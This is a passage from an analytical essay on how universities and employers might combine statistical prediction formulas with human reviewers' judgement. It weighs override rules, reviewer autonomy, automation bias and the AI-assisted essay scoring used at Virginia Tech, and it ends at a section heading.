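A later experiment avoided some of these problems. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Autonomy in Mechanical Prediction on Perceived Stakeholder Perceptions*, recruited 269 people with experience of hiring decisions through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants predicted the job performance of 40 ticket agents hired by an airline, using a mental ability test, a conscientiousness questionnaire and an interview rating. A supervisor had rated each agent's performance three months after hiring. Budzynski's thesis analyses the same experiment in more detail.

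The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four procedures. The fixed rule weighted the ability test at 53%, conscientiousness at 28% and the interview at 19%, based on earlier research. Participants rated their autonomy and their willingness to use the procedure on five-point scales.

| Procedure | Perceived autonomy | Willingness to use | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic judgement | 4.23 | 3.48 | .16 |
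| Adjusting the rule's predictions | 4.15 | 3.42 | .28 |
| Choosing the weights | 4.05 | 3.38 | .31 |
| Fixed rule | 3.25 | 3.19 | .36 |

Like the students, these participants felt much less autonomy under the fixed rule, which again made the most accurate predictions. But having some control clearly improved their predictions, while it had helped the students only slightly. Control also affected their willingness to use the procedure much less than it had affected the students'. Neumann and colleagues estimate the effect on willingness at 0.28 standard deviations, with a plausible range from zero to 0.56, and Budzynski found no significant difference among the four procedures.

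Several things may explain the weaker effect on willingness. Each participant tried only one procedure, so nobody could resent the fixed rule for allowing less freedom than another. Participants also read that rules predict better than intuition and that adjusting a rule's predictions usually makes them worse, which may have persuaded some people or led them to guess what answer the researchers wanted. Finally, 43 people used the fixed rule, while 93 could adjust it. Random assignment would hardly ever produce that gap, so the study may have lost more people from some groups than others, which could have biased the comparison.

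Unexpectedly, participants under the fixed rule were about as afraid of losing their jobs to a formula as those who used their own judgement (2.99 compared with 3.02 out of 5). They did expect other people to think them less competent (3.77 compared with 4.39). A fixed rule may therefore hurt reviewers' pride without making them more afraid of losing their jobs.

The gain in validity from .16 to .28 may overstate what a careful reviewer would gain. Kuncel and colleagues found an average of .28 for holistic predictions of job performance, so the people judging alone in this experiment did unusually badly. Their low starting point also helps to explain why adjusting looked so good. Suppose that someone's own predictions have a validity of .16, the rule's have .36, and the two sets correlate .50 with each other. Averaging them gives

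(.16 + .36) ÷ √(2 + 2 × .50) = .30

This is close to the .28 that people achieved by adjusting the rule. They may have done little more than move the rule's prediction partway toward their own. Doing so makes a poor judge more accurate, but still less accurate than the unadjusted rule.

The participants saw only the three scores that went into the rule, so they had no extra information to improve its predictions. The experiment therefore measured the accuracy lost when people adjust predictions, without any of the gains that extra information might bring. Reviewers with letters and essays might lose less accuracy by adjusting, or even gain some, as some lenders did, although most of the bail judges lost accuracy despite having extra information.

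### When a weaker procedure selects better

Control may still be worth its cost if it leads more reviewers to use a formula. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fixed formula has a validity of .50 and reviewers working alone reach .35. If only 40% of reviewers agree to use the formula, then

average validity = 0.4 × .50 + 0.6 × .35 = .41

Now suppose that the university lets reviewers adjust the formula. Their changes lower its validity to .45, but 80% of them use it:

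average validity = 0.8 × .45 + 0.2 × .35 = .43

The adjustable formula predicts less well but leads to better selection overall, because it improves twice as many decisions. The gain is small. If each reviewer fills the same share of places and admits one applicant in ten, the .02 difference in validity raises average first-year grades by about 0.02 points.

The advantage also disappears easily. The adjustable formula's validity is .10 higher than that of a reviewer's own judgement, compared with .15 for the fixed formula, so one and a half times as many reviewers must use it for the two to do equally well. If 40% would use the fixed formula, more than 60% must use the adjustable one for it to do better. If reviewers' changes lowered its validity from .45 to .42, it would do worse than the fixed one even if 80% used it.

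No study has measured both uptake and validity in an admissions office, but combining two of the experiments gives a rough idea. Bohlen and colleagues found that 51.1% of people would use a fixed model and 73.9% an adjustable one. If hiring staff made the same choices and achieved the validities in the ticket agent experiment, the fixed rule would have an average validity of about .26 across all staff and the adjustable one about .25. A rule with self-chosen weights would average about .27 if it were as popular as the adjustable one, but nobody has tested whether it is. These figures are too close, and the tasks too different, to say which rule is best, but higher uptake may not make up for the accuracy that adjustments lose.

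A university could also try to persuade more reviewers to use the fixed formula. In the invented example, the fixed formula would beat the adjustable one if a little over 53% of reviewers used it instead of 40%. *Naar een professionelere selectiepsychologie* (Neumann, Niessen and Meijer, 2025), an overview of Neumann's doctoral research, reports that training increased the use of formulas. But the effect did not last, according to *Marvin Neumann*, a summary of the thesis by the Dutch graduate school IOPS. The university would probably have to repeat the training, perhaps before every admissions round.

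This calculation assumes that reviewers are free to ignore the formula. If the university can make it compulsory, the fixed formula gives .50 for every applicant and the adjustable one .45, and allowing adjustments no longer increases use of the formula. Average grades under a compulsory fixed formula would be about 0.07 points higher than under an optional adjustable one, more than three times the gain from making an optional fixed formula adjustable.

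Admissions formulas can be made compulsory. Denmark, for example, uses a grade-average ranking without asking the staff of each programme to agree to it. A central office can calculate the scores and send the offers without a reviewer opening a file. A formula is harder to enforce in hiring, because a manager who dislikes the result can often find a reason to restart the search or discourage the candidate. University reviewers can also get around a formula that includes their ratings by giving the highest rating to the applicant they want, since the formula counts it the same as an honest rating.

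The argument that reviewers are more likely to use a formula they can override is strongest for an employer whose managers hire independently, and weakest for a university whose central admissions office could enforce the formula. Such a university needs a different reason to allow overrides. It could show that they improve its choices, or argue that reviewers should have a say even if the overrides don't help.

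### Whether reviewers' autonomy matters in itself

*Design for Human Autonomy* (2025), a Delft Design for Values white paper on technology design, treats autonomy as an ethical ideal as well as a description of how people act. It connects autonomy with people's freedom to shape their lives according to their own convictions. This could apply to reviewers, who spend much of their lives at work and may reasonably want their jobs to involve more than passing on a computer's results.

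But when a reviewer chooses between applicants 104 and 100, the decision mainly affects the applicants. The reviewer has power over other people, and such power is usually justified by showing that it serves them or the institution. Suppose the university could enforce either the fixed formula or the adjustable one. The fixed formula, with a validity of .50, would admit about 32 of the 100 applicants with the best future grades, while the adjustable one, with a validity of .45, would admit about 29. Each year, about three of the strongest applicants would lose their places so that reviewers could make adjustments, and it would be hard to justify this to them by saying that the staff prefer to have a say.

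Reviewers have a better argument when they appeal to professional responsibility. Some respondents in the second survey by Neumann and colleagues considered it their professional duty to judge applicants holistically. Leicht-Deobald, Busch and colleagues (2019), in *The Challenges of Algorithm-Based HR Decision-Making for Personal Integrity*, see algorithm-based personnel decisions as a challenge to personal integrity. A reviewer who has to sign a rejection they believe is wrong has a real complaint. But a university can respect the reviewer's conscience by letting them refuse to sign or pass the file to someone else, without letting them decide who gets the place. If the reviewer objects because a clerk entered a mark wrongly, the university should correct the mark for the applicant's sake, whatever it thinks about the reviewer's autonomy.

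A related argument is that somebody must be accountable for each decision, and that it is unfair to hold people accountable for what they could not control. This is true, but the accountable person does not have to be the one who reads the file. The people who choose the target and the weights control the results of a fixed formula, and they can answer for those results, as St George's had to for Franglen's program. Shared control can even make accountability worse. If applicant 100 complains, the reviewer can blame the score, and the designers can say the reviewer was free to change it.

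A more practical concern is that reviewers who only pass on results may lose the ability to notice when the formula has gone wrong. In an experiment on personnel selection, Langer (2020) found that people who saw an automated ranking after reading the applications themselves were more satisfied with their decisions than people who saw it first or not at all. Their confidence in their own ability to select staff also grew faster, but that does not necessarily mean they became more skilled. Reviewers can also keep practising without having the final say, because mechanical synthesis still requires them to read each file closely and form an opinion about it.

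Reviewers' autonomy therefore deserves some weight, mostly as part of having a decent job, but not enough to justify worse choices about applicants. Applicants may also want a person to decide, but that reason is based on their interests, not the reviewers'. A university can give reviewers a say with less loss of accuracy by letting them help choose the rule's weights instead of changing individual predictions. In the ticket agent experiment, people who chose the weights felt almost as autonomous as people who used their own judgement, and they predicted better than those who adjusted the rule case by case. Their weights also applied equally to every applicant. A reviewer who thinks school marks deserve more weight can argue for that before the applications arrive, and if the university agrees, applicant 104 will benefit along with everyone else who has similar marks.

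## Choosing what reviewers may change

A university that adopts a formula has to decide what its reviewers may change. Their power can range from overriding any of the formula's decisions to only having a say in its weights. The table shows what a reviewer could do under each arrangement for applicant 104, who is just below the cut-off, and for applicant 400, whose score in the running example would be about 0.2.

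| Arrangement | Applicant 104 | Applicant 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | Can admit | Can admit |
| Adjustment of up to a quarter of a standard deviation | Can admit | Out of reach |
| Ten overrides a year | Can admit, using one of the ten | Can admit, using one of the ten |
| Second reader | Can admit if the second reader agrees | Can admit if the second reader agrees |
| Rating as an input, with a weight of 0.2 | A high rating may be enough | Out of reach |
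| Say in the weights | Gets in only if new weights favour everyone with similar marks | Very unlikely to get in |

In the ticket agent experiment, people felt almost as much in control when they chose weights or adjusted predictions as when they used their own judgement. The choice of what reviewers may change therefore depends mainly on accuracy.

### Free override

With a free override, the reviewer sees the score and the file before deciding. The reviewer can act alone on any rare fact, however low the applicant ranks, and the university needs hardly any rules. But the hiring managers who most often overrode a test made worse hires, and most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm.

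One reason may be how people combine a model's prediction with their own. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people average the two, giving the algorithm's prediction the same weight every time, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. They call this naïve advice weighting.

Suppose the model predicts grades of 3.0 for applicants 120 and 121, and a reviewer expects 3.4 from both. Applicant 120's file contains convincing evidence that illness lowered the marks. For applicant 121, the reviewer has only the facts the model used but judges them more favorably. If the reviewer averages their own prediction with the model's, both applicants get 3.2. But applicant 121's prediction should stay close to 3.0, and applicant 120's may need to be higher than 3.2.

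In an online experiment, people predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They took a weighted average of its predictions and their own, and their prediction error was 20% to 61% higher as a result. A second experiment showed people which facts the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, and error fell by 25%. In a third, Balakrishnan and colleagues encouraged people to change a prediction only because of information the algorithm lacked, instead of averaging, which cut error by 34%.

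Predicting demand is simpler than interpreting a letter from a school, so admissions reviewers may gain less. Still, a university can easily print the facts behind each score beside it. In the bicycle experiment, explaining the model did little to persuade people to use it, but reviewers who already use a model may make better changes if they know which facts it already uses.

### A limit on the size of the change

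The university can let reviewers move each score up or down by a fixed amount, and then rank everyone by the adjusted scores. Suppose the limit is a quarter of a standard deviation of the applicants' scores, or about 0.22 points in the running example. The cut-off for the top 100 of 1,000 is 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so a reviewer can change the decision only for applicants between 1.03 and 1.53. About 15.1% of applicants score above 1.03 and 6.3% above 1.53, which gives

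share within reach = 15.1% − 6.3% = 8.8%

That is 88 of the 1,000 applicants, ranked roughly 64th to 151st. Reviewers could reject 37 of them who would otherwise be admitted, and admit the other 51. This assumes the cut-off stays fixed, but it would rise if reviewers raised many more scores than they lowered.

The limit reduces the harm from reviewers' mistakes. Even if they replaced all 37 applicants with people from the other 51 for no good reason, the class average would fall by only about 0.03 grade points at a validity of .50.

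The university can also use it to decide which files to read most carefully. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) and found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction as well added almost no further benefit. In admissions, the uncertain decisions are the ones near the cut-off.

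But the facts that best justify an override may concern an applicant too far below the cut-off for the permitted adjustment to matter. If a clerk's mistake puts an excellent applicant 700th, an extra 0.22 points won't get them admitted. The university should correct the mark and recalculate the score, without counting this as an adjustment. A reviewer who knows the cut-off can also choose exactly the change needed to admit a favourite, so for applicants within the limit, the reviewer has almost as much power as with a free override.

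Reviewers may also adjust mostly in one direction. Suppose two reviewers each read 500 randomly assigned files. One raises every score by the full quarter of a standard deviation, while the other changes nothing. Applicants read by the generous reviewer would get about 61 of the 100 places, and the others would get about 39.

Few reviewers would go that far, but people accept welcome scores more readily than unwelcome ones. In an experiment published in The Accounting Review, Lin, Cheng and Humphreys asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate an invented employee with an algorithm's help. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*, about 60% of managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, compared with about 42% when it recommended a low one. Their reluctance to use low ratings was linked to concern about damaging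 their relationship with the employee, rather than to doubts about the algorithm. Letting managers adjust the final score did not make them more willing to use a low rating.

Admissions reviewers rarely have to work with the people they reject, so they should feel less of this pressure. But some visit the same schools every year and may not want to disappoint them. A university that assigns files at random can require each reviewer's adjustments to average zero. A reviewer could still favour particular applicants, but not everyone whose file they read.

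### A fixed number of overrides

The university could instead give its reviewers ten overrides a year. The reviewers would have to compare their reasons across files and save the overrides for the best cases. The university would also know in advance the maximum number of places that overrides could reassign.

However, a count of overrides doesn't reflect how far down the list reviewers go. If their reasons are worthless, 30 overrides for people ranked between 101st and 200th lower the class average by about 0.03 grade points, about as much as ten overrides for people ranked around 400th.

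A fixed quota of overrides doesn't adjust to the number of applicants with unusual circumstances, which varies from year to year. A reviewer with three overrides left at the end of the season may look for cases to use them on, while another who has used all ten can't act on an eleventh good case.

A budget that limits the total loss in expected grades would better account for how far down the ranking reviewers go. With a budget of one grade point, they could admit about ten people ranked between 101st and 200th, or three ranked around 400th. If they could carry any unused budget into the next year, they would have less reason to waste it.

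### A second reader when person and model disagree

An institution could also allow an override only if a second reviewer reads the file without knowing what the first one wanted and reaches the same conclusion. In the earlier invented example of 100 disagreements, the university got 55 right if it allowed no overrides and 63 if it allowed only the 10 that rested on a special fact.

Suppose the second reader backs the 9 special cases in which the first reviewer was right and rejects the tenth. Among the other 90, the second reader has no skill and backs 30 at random. The university then gets

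9 + 1 + 12 + 36 = 58

right, where the 12 are correct overrides among those 30 and the 36 are cases in which it correctly followed the model. A second reader can therefore help without being good at judging ordinary files, as long as that person recognises special facts and turns down most of the other requests.

### Virginia Tech's essay scores

Virginia Tech uses disagreement in a similar way, but to check essay scores rather than admissions decisions. Applicants write four short answers of up to 120 words each. Two people used to score every answer on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Virginia Tech (2025) announced that an AI model would replace one of the first two readers starting in the 2025–26 admissions cycle. A second person now reads the answer if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points. Virginia Tech's *FAQs*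 (2025) describe the AI's job as confirming the human score, and staff still make every admissions decision.

Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrolment management, explained the system in a Forbes interview that COWC reposted. Three language models score each answer, and a majority vote determines the final score. The university's researchers tried several other designs and found that this one had the least bias and produced scores closest to those of human readers. Human and AI readers see only the question and the answer, without details that identify the applicant.

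The clearest benefit is the time saved. The university received 57,622 applications for 7,000 places in the previous cycle, so it had about 230,000 answers to score. If each answer takes two minutes to read, replacing one reader per answer saves about 7,700 hours. This is close to the estimate of at least 8,000 hours that Espinoza gave Gecker (2025) in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*.

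Extra readings will take some of that time. Suppose, with invented figures, the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Two scores for the same answer would then differ by more than four points 3% or 4% of the time, and by more than two points about a quarter of the time. Second readers would need about 1,900 hours, and about two-thirds of applicants would have at least one answer reread.

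The real rate depends on how well the AI and the readers agree, which can vary between institutions. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) compared marks from three AI models with human marks at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. Agreement was moderate and uneven, and no model was best at all three universities. Averaging the models' marks came close to the best result at each university without anyone needing to know which model to choose. This gives some support to Virginia Tech's use of three models. A university that copies the procedure should measure disagreement on its own essays before it sets a threshold.

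In August 2025 Espinoza said that research papers on the system would follow. Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reported in January that thousands of students would hear back about their applications sooner because of AI, and named Virginia Tech among the universities using it. Espinoza and Pacheco's *Admissions in the Age of AI* (2026) presented the system as a case study at a conference session in April. In their summary, they credit it with consistency and fairness but give no figures for its accuracy or for how often a second person had to step in.

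The procedure can catch a mistake only if one reader makes it and the other doesn't. Virginia Tech trained its AI on past essays and the scoring rubric. If earlier readers undervalued some kind of answer, the AI may do so too, and its score will seem to confirm a human reader's low one.

Close agreement is also little evidence that the scores predict how students do. There is some evidence that essay scores can. *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* describes language models trained on human ratings of seven personal qualities in 3,131 essays. In a national sample of 309,594 applicants, the models' scores improved predictions of who would graduate within six years. Virginia Tech could eventually run the same test on its own scores.

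### A rating as one input to the formula

With mechanical synthesis, reviewers only supply ratings and cannot override anything. How much a rating helps depends on its validity and on how closely it follows the model's prediction. If the model has a validity of .50, the rating has one of .30, and the two correlate r, the best possible weighting reaches

√[(.50² + .30² − 2 × .50 × .30 × r) ÷ (1 − r²)]

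and a plain average of the two, after putting them on the same scale, reaches

(.50 + .30) ÷ √(2 + 2r)

| Correlation between model and rating | Best weighting | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | .56 | .54 |
| .40 | .51 | .48 |
| .60 | .50 | .45 |

When the rating correlates .40 with the model's prediction, it adds almost nothing even with the best weights, and a plain average of the two predicts worse than the model alone. At .10, the rating is well worth having. It can raise validity from .50 to .56, which raises average first-year grades by about 0.06 points when the university admits one applicant in ten. At .60, the rating adds nothing, because the model already contains everything in it that predicts grades.

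Reviewers should therefore rate what the model's data do not cover. If a reviewer gives a high rating because of high marks, the formula counts the marks twice. A rating with a validity of only .20 that was uncorrelated with the model's prediction would raise the combined validity to .54, compared with .51 for a more accurate rating that overlaps with the prediction.

The university could ask reviewers what the letters and essays suggest about how an applicant will do, and hide the marks and test results until they have given their view. Virginia Tech's readers already see only the applicants' answers. Some information can't be judged this way. For example, a reviewer can't tell whether a bereavement lowered an applicant's marks without seeing when the marks fell.

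People tend to overlook this overlap when they combine information in their heads. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and ignored the correlation between the two, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). Ignoring the correlation is known as correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a model of when AI advice improves or worsens people's decisions.

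In the example, a reviewer who assumed the rating and the model were uncorrelated would weight them in proportion to their validities, five to three in favor of the model. If they actually correlate .40, the combined score has a validity of .50, the same as the model's alone, so the reviewer's reading would not have improved the prediction.

The university can avoid this by using a formula, even if it doesn't know the correlation exactly. Giving the model twice the weight of the rating comes within .01 of the best validity whether the correlation is .10 or .40. Once the university has outcomes, it can estimate the weight from its own students.

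Reviewers can still exaggerate ratings to help a favourite. If the university rescales every reviewer's ratings to the same average and spread, a reviewer who inflates one applicant's rating lowers the standing of the other applicants they rated. A fixed weight on ratings gives too little influence to a rare, decisive fact. The university can use ratings in the formula to capture ordinary impressions, and allow overrides only for specific facts that a second reader has confirmed. On the evidence so far, I think this combination would suit the programme in the running example better than any single arrangement.

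### A say in the weights

The narrowest power reviewers can have is to help decide how much each input counts. They agree on the weights before applications arrive, and the formula alone then determines each applicant's score. Reviewers can't adjust the weights for a particular applicant unless they already know who will apply.

In the experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys, letting managers change how much the algorithm counted different parts of the customer feedback worked better than letting them adjust the final score. When the algorithm recommended a low rating, 63% of the managers who could change these weights used it, so the gap in use between high and low ratings disappeared. UNSW BusinessThink attributes this to managers feeling that they understood the algorithm, rather than to a greater sense of autonomy.

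The experiment measured whether managers used the algorithm, not whether their ratings were accurate. Managers could also see how new weights changed the result, so some may have looked for weights that gave the employee a better rating. An admissions office can prevent this by finalizing the weights before anyone sees an applicant's score.

Small changes to the weights have little effect, as one would expect from Dawes's results with random weights. Giving 0.7 to marks and 0.3 to the test would put applicant 104 ahead of applicant 100, but if marks and test results correlate about .5, only around 8 of the 100 places would go to different people. Small changes therefore limit both the damage from a committee's odd views and the benefit from its expertise. Letting reviewers choose the weights makes most sense when the file contains little that the formula has not already used, because it gives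 them no way to act on what they learn from an applicant's letter.

### Rating before seeing the score

Whichever arrangement the university chooses, reviewers should record their own rating before they see the model's score. A rating they give afterwards will partly repeat the score, so the formula will count the score twice. Independent ratings also matter for a procedure like Virginia Tech's. If readers knew that the AI had given an answer 7 points, they could avoid a second reading by giving it 9 instead of 10.

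A recommendation can also influence reviewers who don't believe it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model people who treat a recommendation as a default and expect to suffer for departing from it, for example through an audit or through blame if their decision goes wrong.

To apply their model to admissions, suppose that rejecting a student who would pass and admitting one who would fail are equally bad mistakes, each with a cost of 1. Leaving aside the limit on places, the reviewer should admit anyone whose risk of failing is at most 50%. Now suppose the model recommends rejection, and the reviewer expects blame worth another 1 if the student gets in and fails. The highest risk the reviewer will accept falls to

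1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1) = 33%

An applicant with a 40% risk will lose the place, even though the reviewer's own estimate favours admission.

Institutions see outcomes only for the applicants they select, a problem known as selective labels. A reviewer who rejects someone the model recommended therefore runs much less risk of blame than one who admits someone the model recommended rejecting.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should make the more intimidating recommendation less often, and make none when it is unsure. The university could leave out "admit" or "reject" for the 88 applicants near the cut-off. It might have to hide their scores too, because reviewers can read a low score as a recommendation to reject. Withholding recommendations or scores loses some information, so it helps only if reviewers have useful private information that they would otherwise be afraid to act on.

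An experiment supports designing advice around how people use it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, asked people to make 25 decisions in an invented hiring task and randomly varied which algorithm advised them. People did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that they would follow it only when uncertain. Those who had its advice did better than both people without advice and any of the algorithms alone.

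That result is unusual. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms, and people using algorithms. People using algorithms did best in only 16 of them. Nobody in McLaughlin and Spiess's experiment was risking a job or a reputation, so the result may not carry over to an admissions office. A university that wants to design advice this way needs to know how its reviewers decide without help, which it can learn by having them rate applicants before they see the score.

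The main drawback of this order is reading time. At 15 minutes a file, rating all 1,000 applicants takes 250 hours, compared with 22 for the 88 near the cut-off. But if reviewers read only those 88, they will know that every file has a score near the cut-off. The university can make this less obvious by mixing in some files from higher and lower on the list.

### Written reasons and a log

After the reviewer has seen the score, the university can require a written reason for any change. The most useful reasons name a fact that someone else can check. For applicant 104, the reviewer might write:

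- **Fact:** marks were 1.5 standard deviations above average in three terms and 0.7 in the fourth, when a parent died.
- **Source:** the school's letter and the term reports.
- **Already in the formula?** The average mark is, but the bereavement is not.
- **Expected effect:** first-year grades 0.1 points higher than predicted.
- **Who loses the place:** applicant 100.

A form like this pushes reviewers to use only their private information, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did with participants in their most successful experiment. By contrast, a comment like "a strong character who will contribute a lot" could describe hundreds of applicants, and nobody could show that it was wrong.

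People can also write reasons to fit a decision they have already made. In an experiment reported in *Narratives in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Stubbs found that supervisors wrote more or less favourable evaluations depending on what they had an incentive to say. A second reader should therefore check the fact in the file rather than judge how persuasive the reason sounds.

Asking for reasons only when reviewers depart from the model also makes agreeing less work, so some reviewers will drop a good override to avoid the form. That may be acceptable if most overrides are poor, since the form will discourage those too. The university can reduce the imbalance by keeping the form short and asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the reviewer followed the model.

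The log should record the model's version and score, the reviewer's rating before and after seeing the score, the reason, the final decision and the applicant who lost the place. The university needs these records to audit its overrides, and they can reveal patterns across files, such as a reviewer who only moves applicants up. The log also has to include the files that reviewers left unchanged, because ten overrides in 20 files is a much higher rate than ten in 500.

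## Checking that reviewers neither ignore nor copy the score

Suppose a clerk mistypes a mark, so applicant 104 gets a score of 1.10 instead of 1.40. A reviewer who accepts every score will let the mistake stand, and applicant 104 will lose a place. A reviewer who never looks at the scores won't be misled by this one, but also gains nothing from the model's predictions for the other 999 applicants.

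Psychologists call copying the score automation bias. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, describe it as excessive compliance with a system when its assessment is wrong. If reviewers either copy the score or ignore it, only one of the two judgments affects the decision. Neither failure is obvious from outside. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports survey data in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review. A firm can meet that standard even if its reviewers approve every recommendation without reading it.

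### Two scores for the same applicant

During the 2022 admissions cycle, Lee and colleagues tested whether the score that officers saw affected whom they admitted. The most direct test would have been to give officers inflated scores for some applicants and deflated scores for others, but that would have meant knowingly harming real people. The researchers instead relied on the fact that similarly accurate models often make different predictions about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity.

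They built two models that predicted whether the university would admit an applicant. Both used the same method and the same facts from the application form, including grades, courses, essays and activities, but not admission test scores or recommendation letters. The only difference was that the first learned from applications in 2020–21 and the second also learned from those in 2019–20. In a validation test, the first model ranked a random admitted applicant above a random rejected one 86.9% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the second.

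Officers saw each prediction as a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of applicants at each level. The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, most often those in the middle of the range. For each application, officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

This was ethically acceptable because nobody knew which model was better. The second had done slightly better in tests, but its older data might have been out of date. No applicant therefore got a score from a model the researchers knew to be worse, and no score determined a decision by itself. An ethics board approved the study. Lee and colleagues still acknowledge a real consequence for applicants whose officers happened to see the lower score. Any university that picks one of two equally good models exposes its applicants to the same luck, usually without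 knowing which of them it disadvantaged.

| Model that gave the higher score | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Difference in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7,166 | 4.20% | 4.48% | 0.29 (0.48) |
| Second | 7,139 | 3.71% | 4.27% | 0.56 (0.46) |
| Either | 14,305 | 3.96% | 4.38% | 0.42 (0.33) |

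Lee and colleagues report little evidence that the choice of score swayed officers. The results rule out copying. The university admitted 5.4% of applicants, so an office that went by the score alone would have admitted only people who scored 10, and the random draw would have decided many cases.

### How much influence the results allow

A moderate influence is harder to rule out. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of seeing the higher score is

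0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.33 = −0.23 to 1.07 percentage points

This range is wide relative to the low admission rate. Among every 1,000 applicants on whom the models disagreed, officers admitted about 40 when they saw the lower score. Seeing the higher score could have led them to admit anywhere from 2 fewer to 11 more (a 27% increase). The best estimate is 4 more, an 11% increase. If that is the true effect, the university would need almost five admissions cycles of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

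Lee and colleagues also checked whether the effect grew as the two scores moved further apart, as it should if officers were following them. Its direction kept changing, and they attributed the few significant results to chance. However, their breakdown gives the effect the wrong sign for applicants whom the first model scored higher. The admission rates printed alongside show, for example, that when the first model's score was three points higher, officers admitted 5.3% of applicants if they saw that score and 1.6% if they saw the other.

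With the signs corrected, the evidence of influence is stronger. Among applicants whose scores were two to six points apart, officers admitted about 3.1% when they saw the lower score and 4.2% when they saw the higher one. On its own, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But it comes from choosing a cut-off after seeing the data. Also, when the scores were five points apart, officers admitted 1 of 230 applicants when they saw the higher score and 11 of 232 when they saw the lower one. No plausible way of using scores would produce that, so the overall pattern may be partly luck too.

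The experiment also does not show what officers would have done without a score, because every application had one. Lee and colleagues suggest that a small effect could mean either that officers paid little attention to the score or that they relied on it but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same.

Officers may have had good reason to ignore the score. The score estimated what earlier officers would have decided, mostly from facts that were also in the file, so an officer who had read the file closely might have learned little from it. But the university had introduced the score partly to stop busy officers from overlooking strong applicants, and it couldn't do that if they ignored it when they were short of time. The experiment did not follow students after admission, so its results can't show whether officers who ignored the score were using good judgement or neglecting useful information.

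### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known evidence that people rely too much on good models comes from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each for a software job and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The CVs described real people who had taken an international skills test, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters got a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

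Some recruiters worked alone. The others had an AI that was correct about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was. They practised on the first 12 CVs, with feedback, before the 32 that counted.

| Accuracy of the AI | How often recruiters followed it | Seconds per CV | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
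| Over 99% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Dell'Acqua argues that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop checking it. Suppose a recruiter thinks reading a CV carefully is worth the effort only if the AI has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. The recruiter will check an AI that is wrong 25% of the time, but not one that is wrong 15% of the time. If careful reading always gives the right answer, the recruiter will make no mistakes with the worse AI and get 15% of decisions wrong with the better one.

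The experiment supports only part of this argument. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 50% longer on each CV than those with the 85% AI. But those with the 85% AI took about as long as recruiters with no AI, so it's hard to say that the better AI made them less attentive. The two AI groups were also about equally accurate in their decisions. Recruiters with the worse AI scored higher only on a ten-point scale that took their confidence into account, and even that difference was borderline (p of about .05).

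Careful reading was also far from perfect, since recruiters working alone got 28% of CVs wrong. Recruiters given the 85%-accurate AI would have done about ten percentage points better by copying it every time. The figures imply that they overrode it on about 26 of every 100 CVs, correcting roughly 8 mistakes and making 18 new ones, so their main problem was overriding too often. On this evidence, a university should not choose a worse model to keep its reviewers alert.

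### Monitors who leave the largest errors alone

Overriding less often would help only if reviewers kept the overrides that improve predictions. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether people correct a model when its predictions are most wrong. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each student and a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. One group had to accept the recommendation, while the other could change it.

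People who could change the recommendations did so 63% of the time, so they were not just approving whatever they saw. But they were no more likely to change the recommendations with the largest errors (60%) than the rest (64%). Their changes averaged 9.6 percentile points when the error was large and 11.3 when it was smaller. Their final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 points, slightly worse than the 17.4 for the group that could not make changes.

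Sele and Chugunova correctly conclude that human monitors failed to act as an emergency brake, but carelessness may not be the reason. The model made its largest errors on students whose nine facts were misleading. The monitors had only the same nine facts, so they couldn't tell when the model was badly wrong.

Child-welfare workers who screen hotline calls did better in a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues that Lee and colleagues cite. They were less likely to follow a risk score when the computer had displayed it incorrectly, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them. An admissions reviewer can do the same if the file contains the school's own report of applicant 104's marks.

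### Harsh marks that teachers let stand

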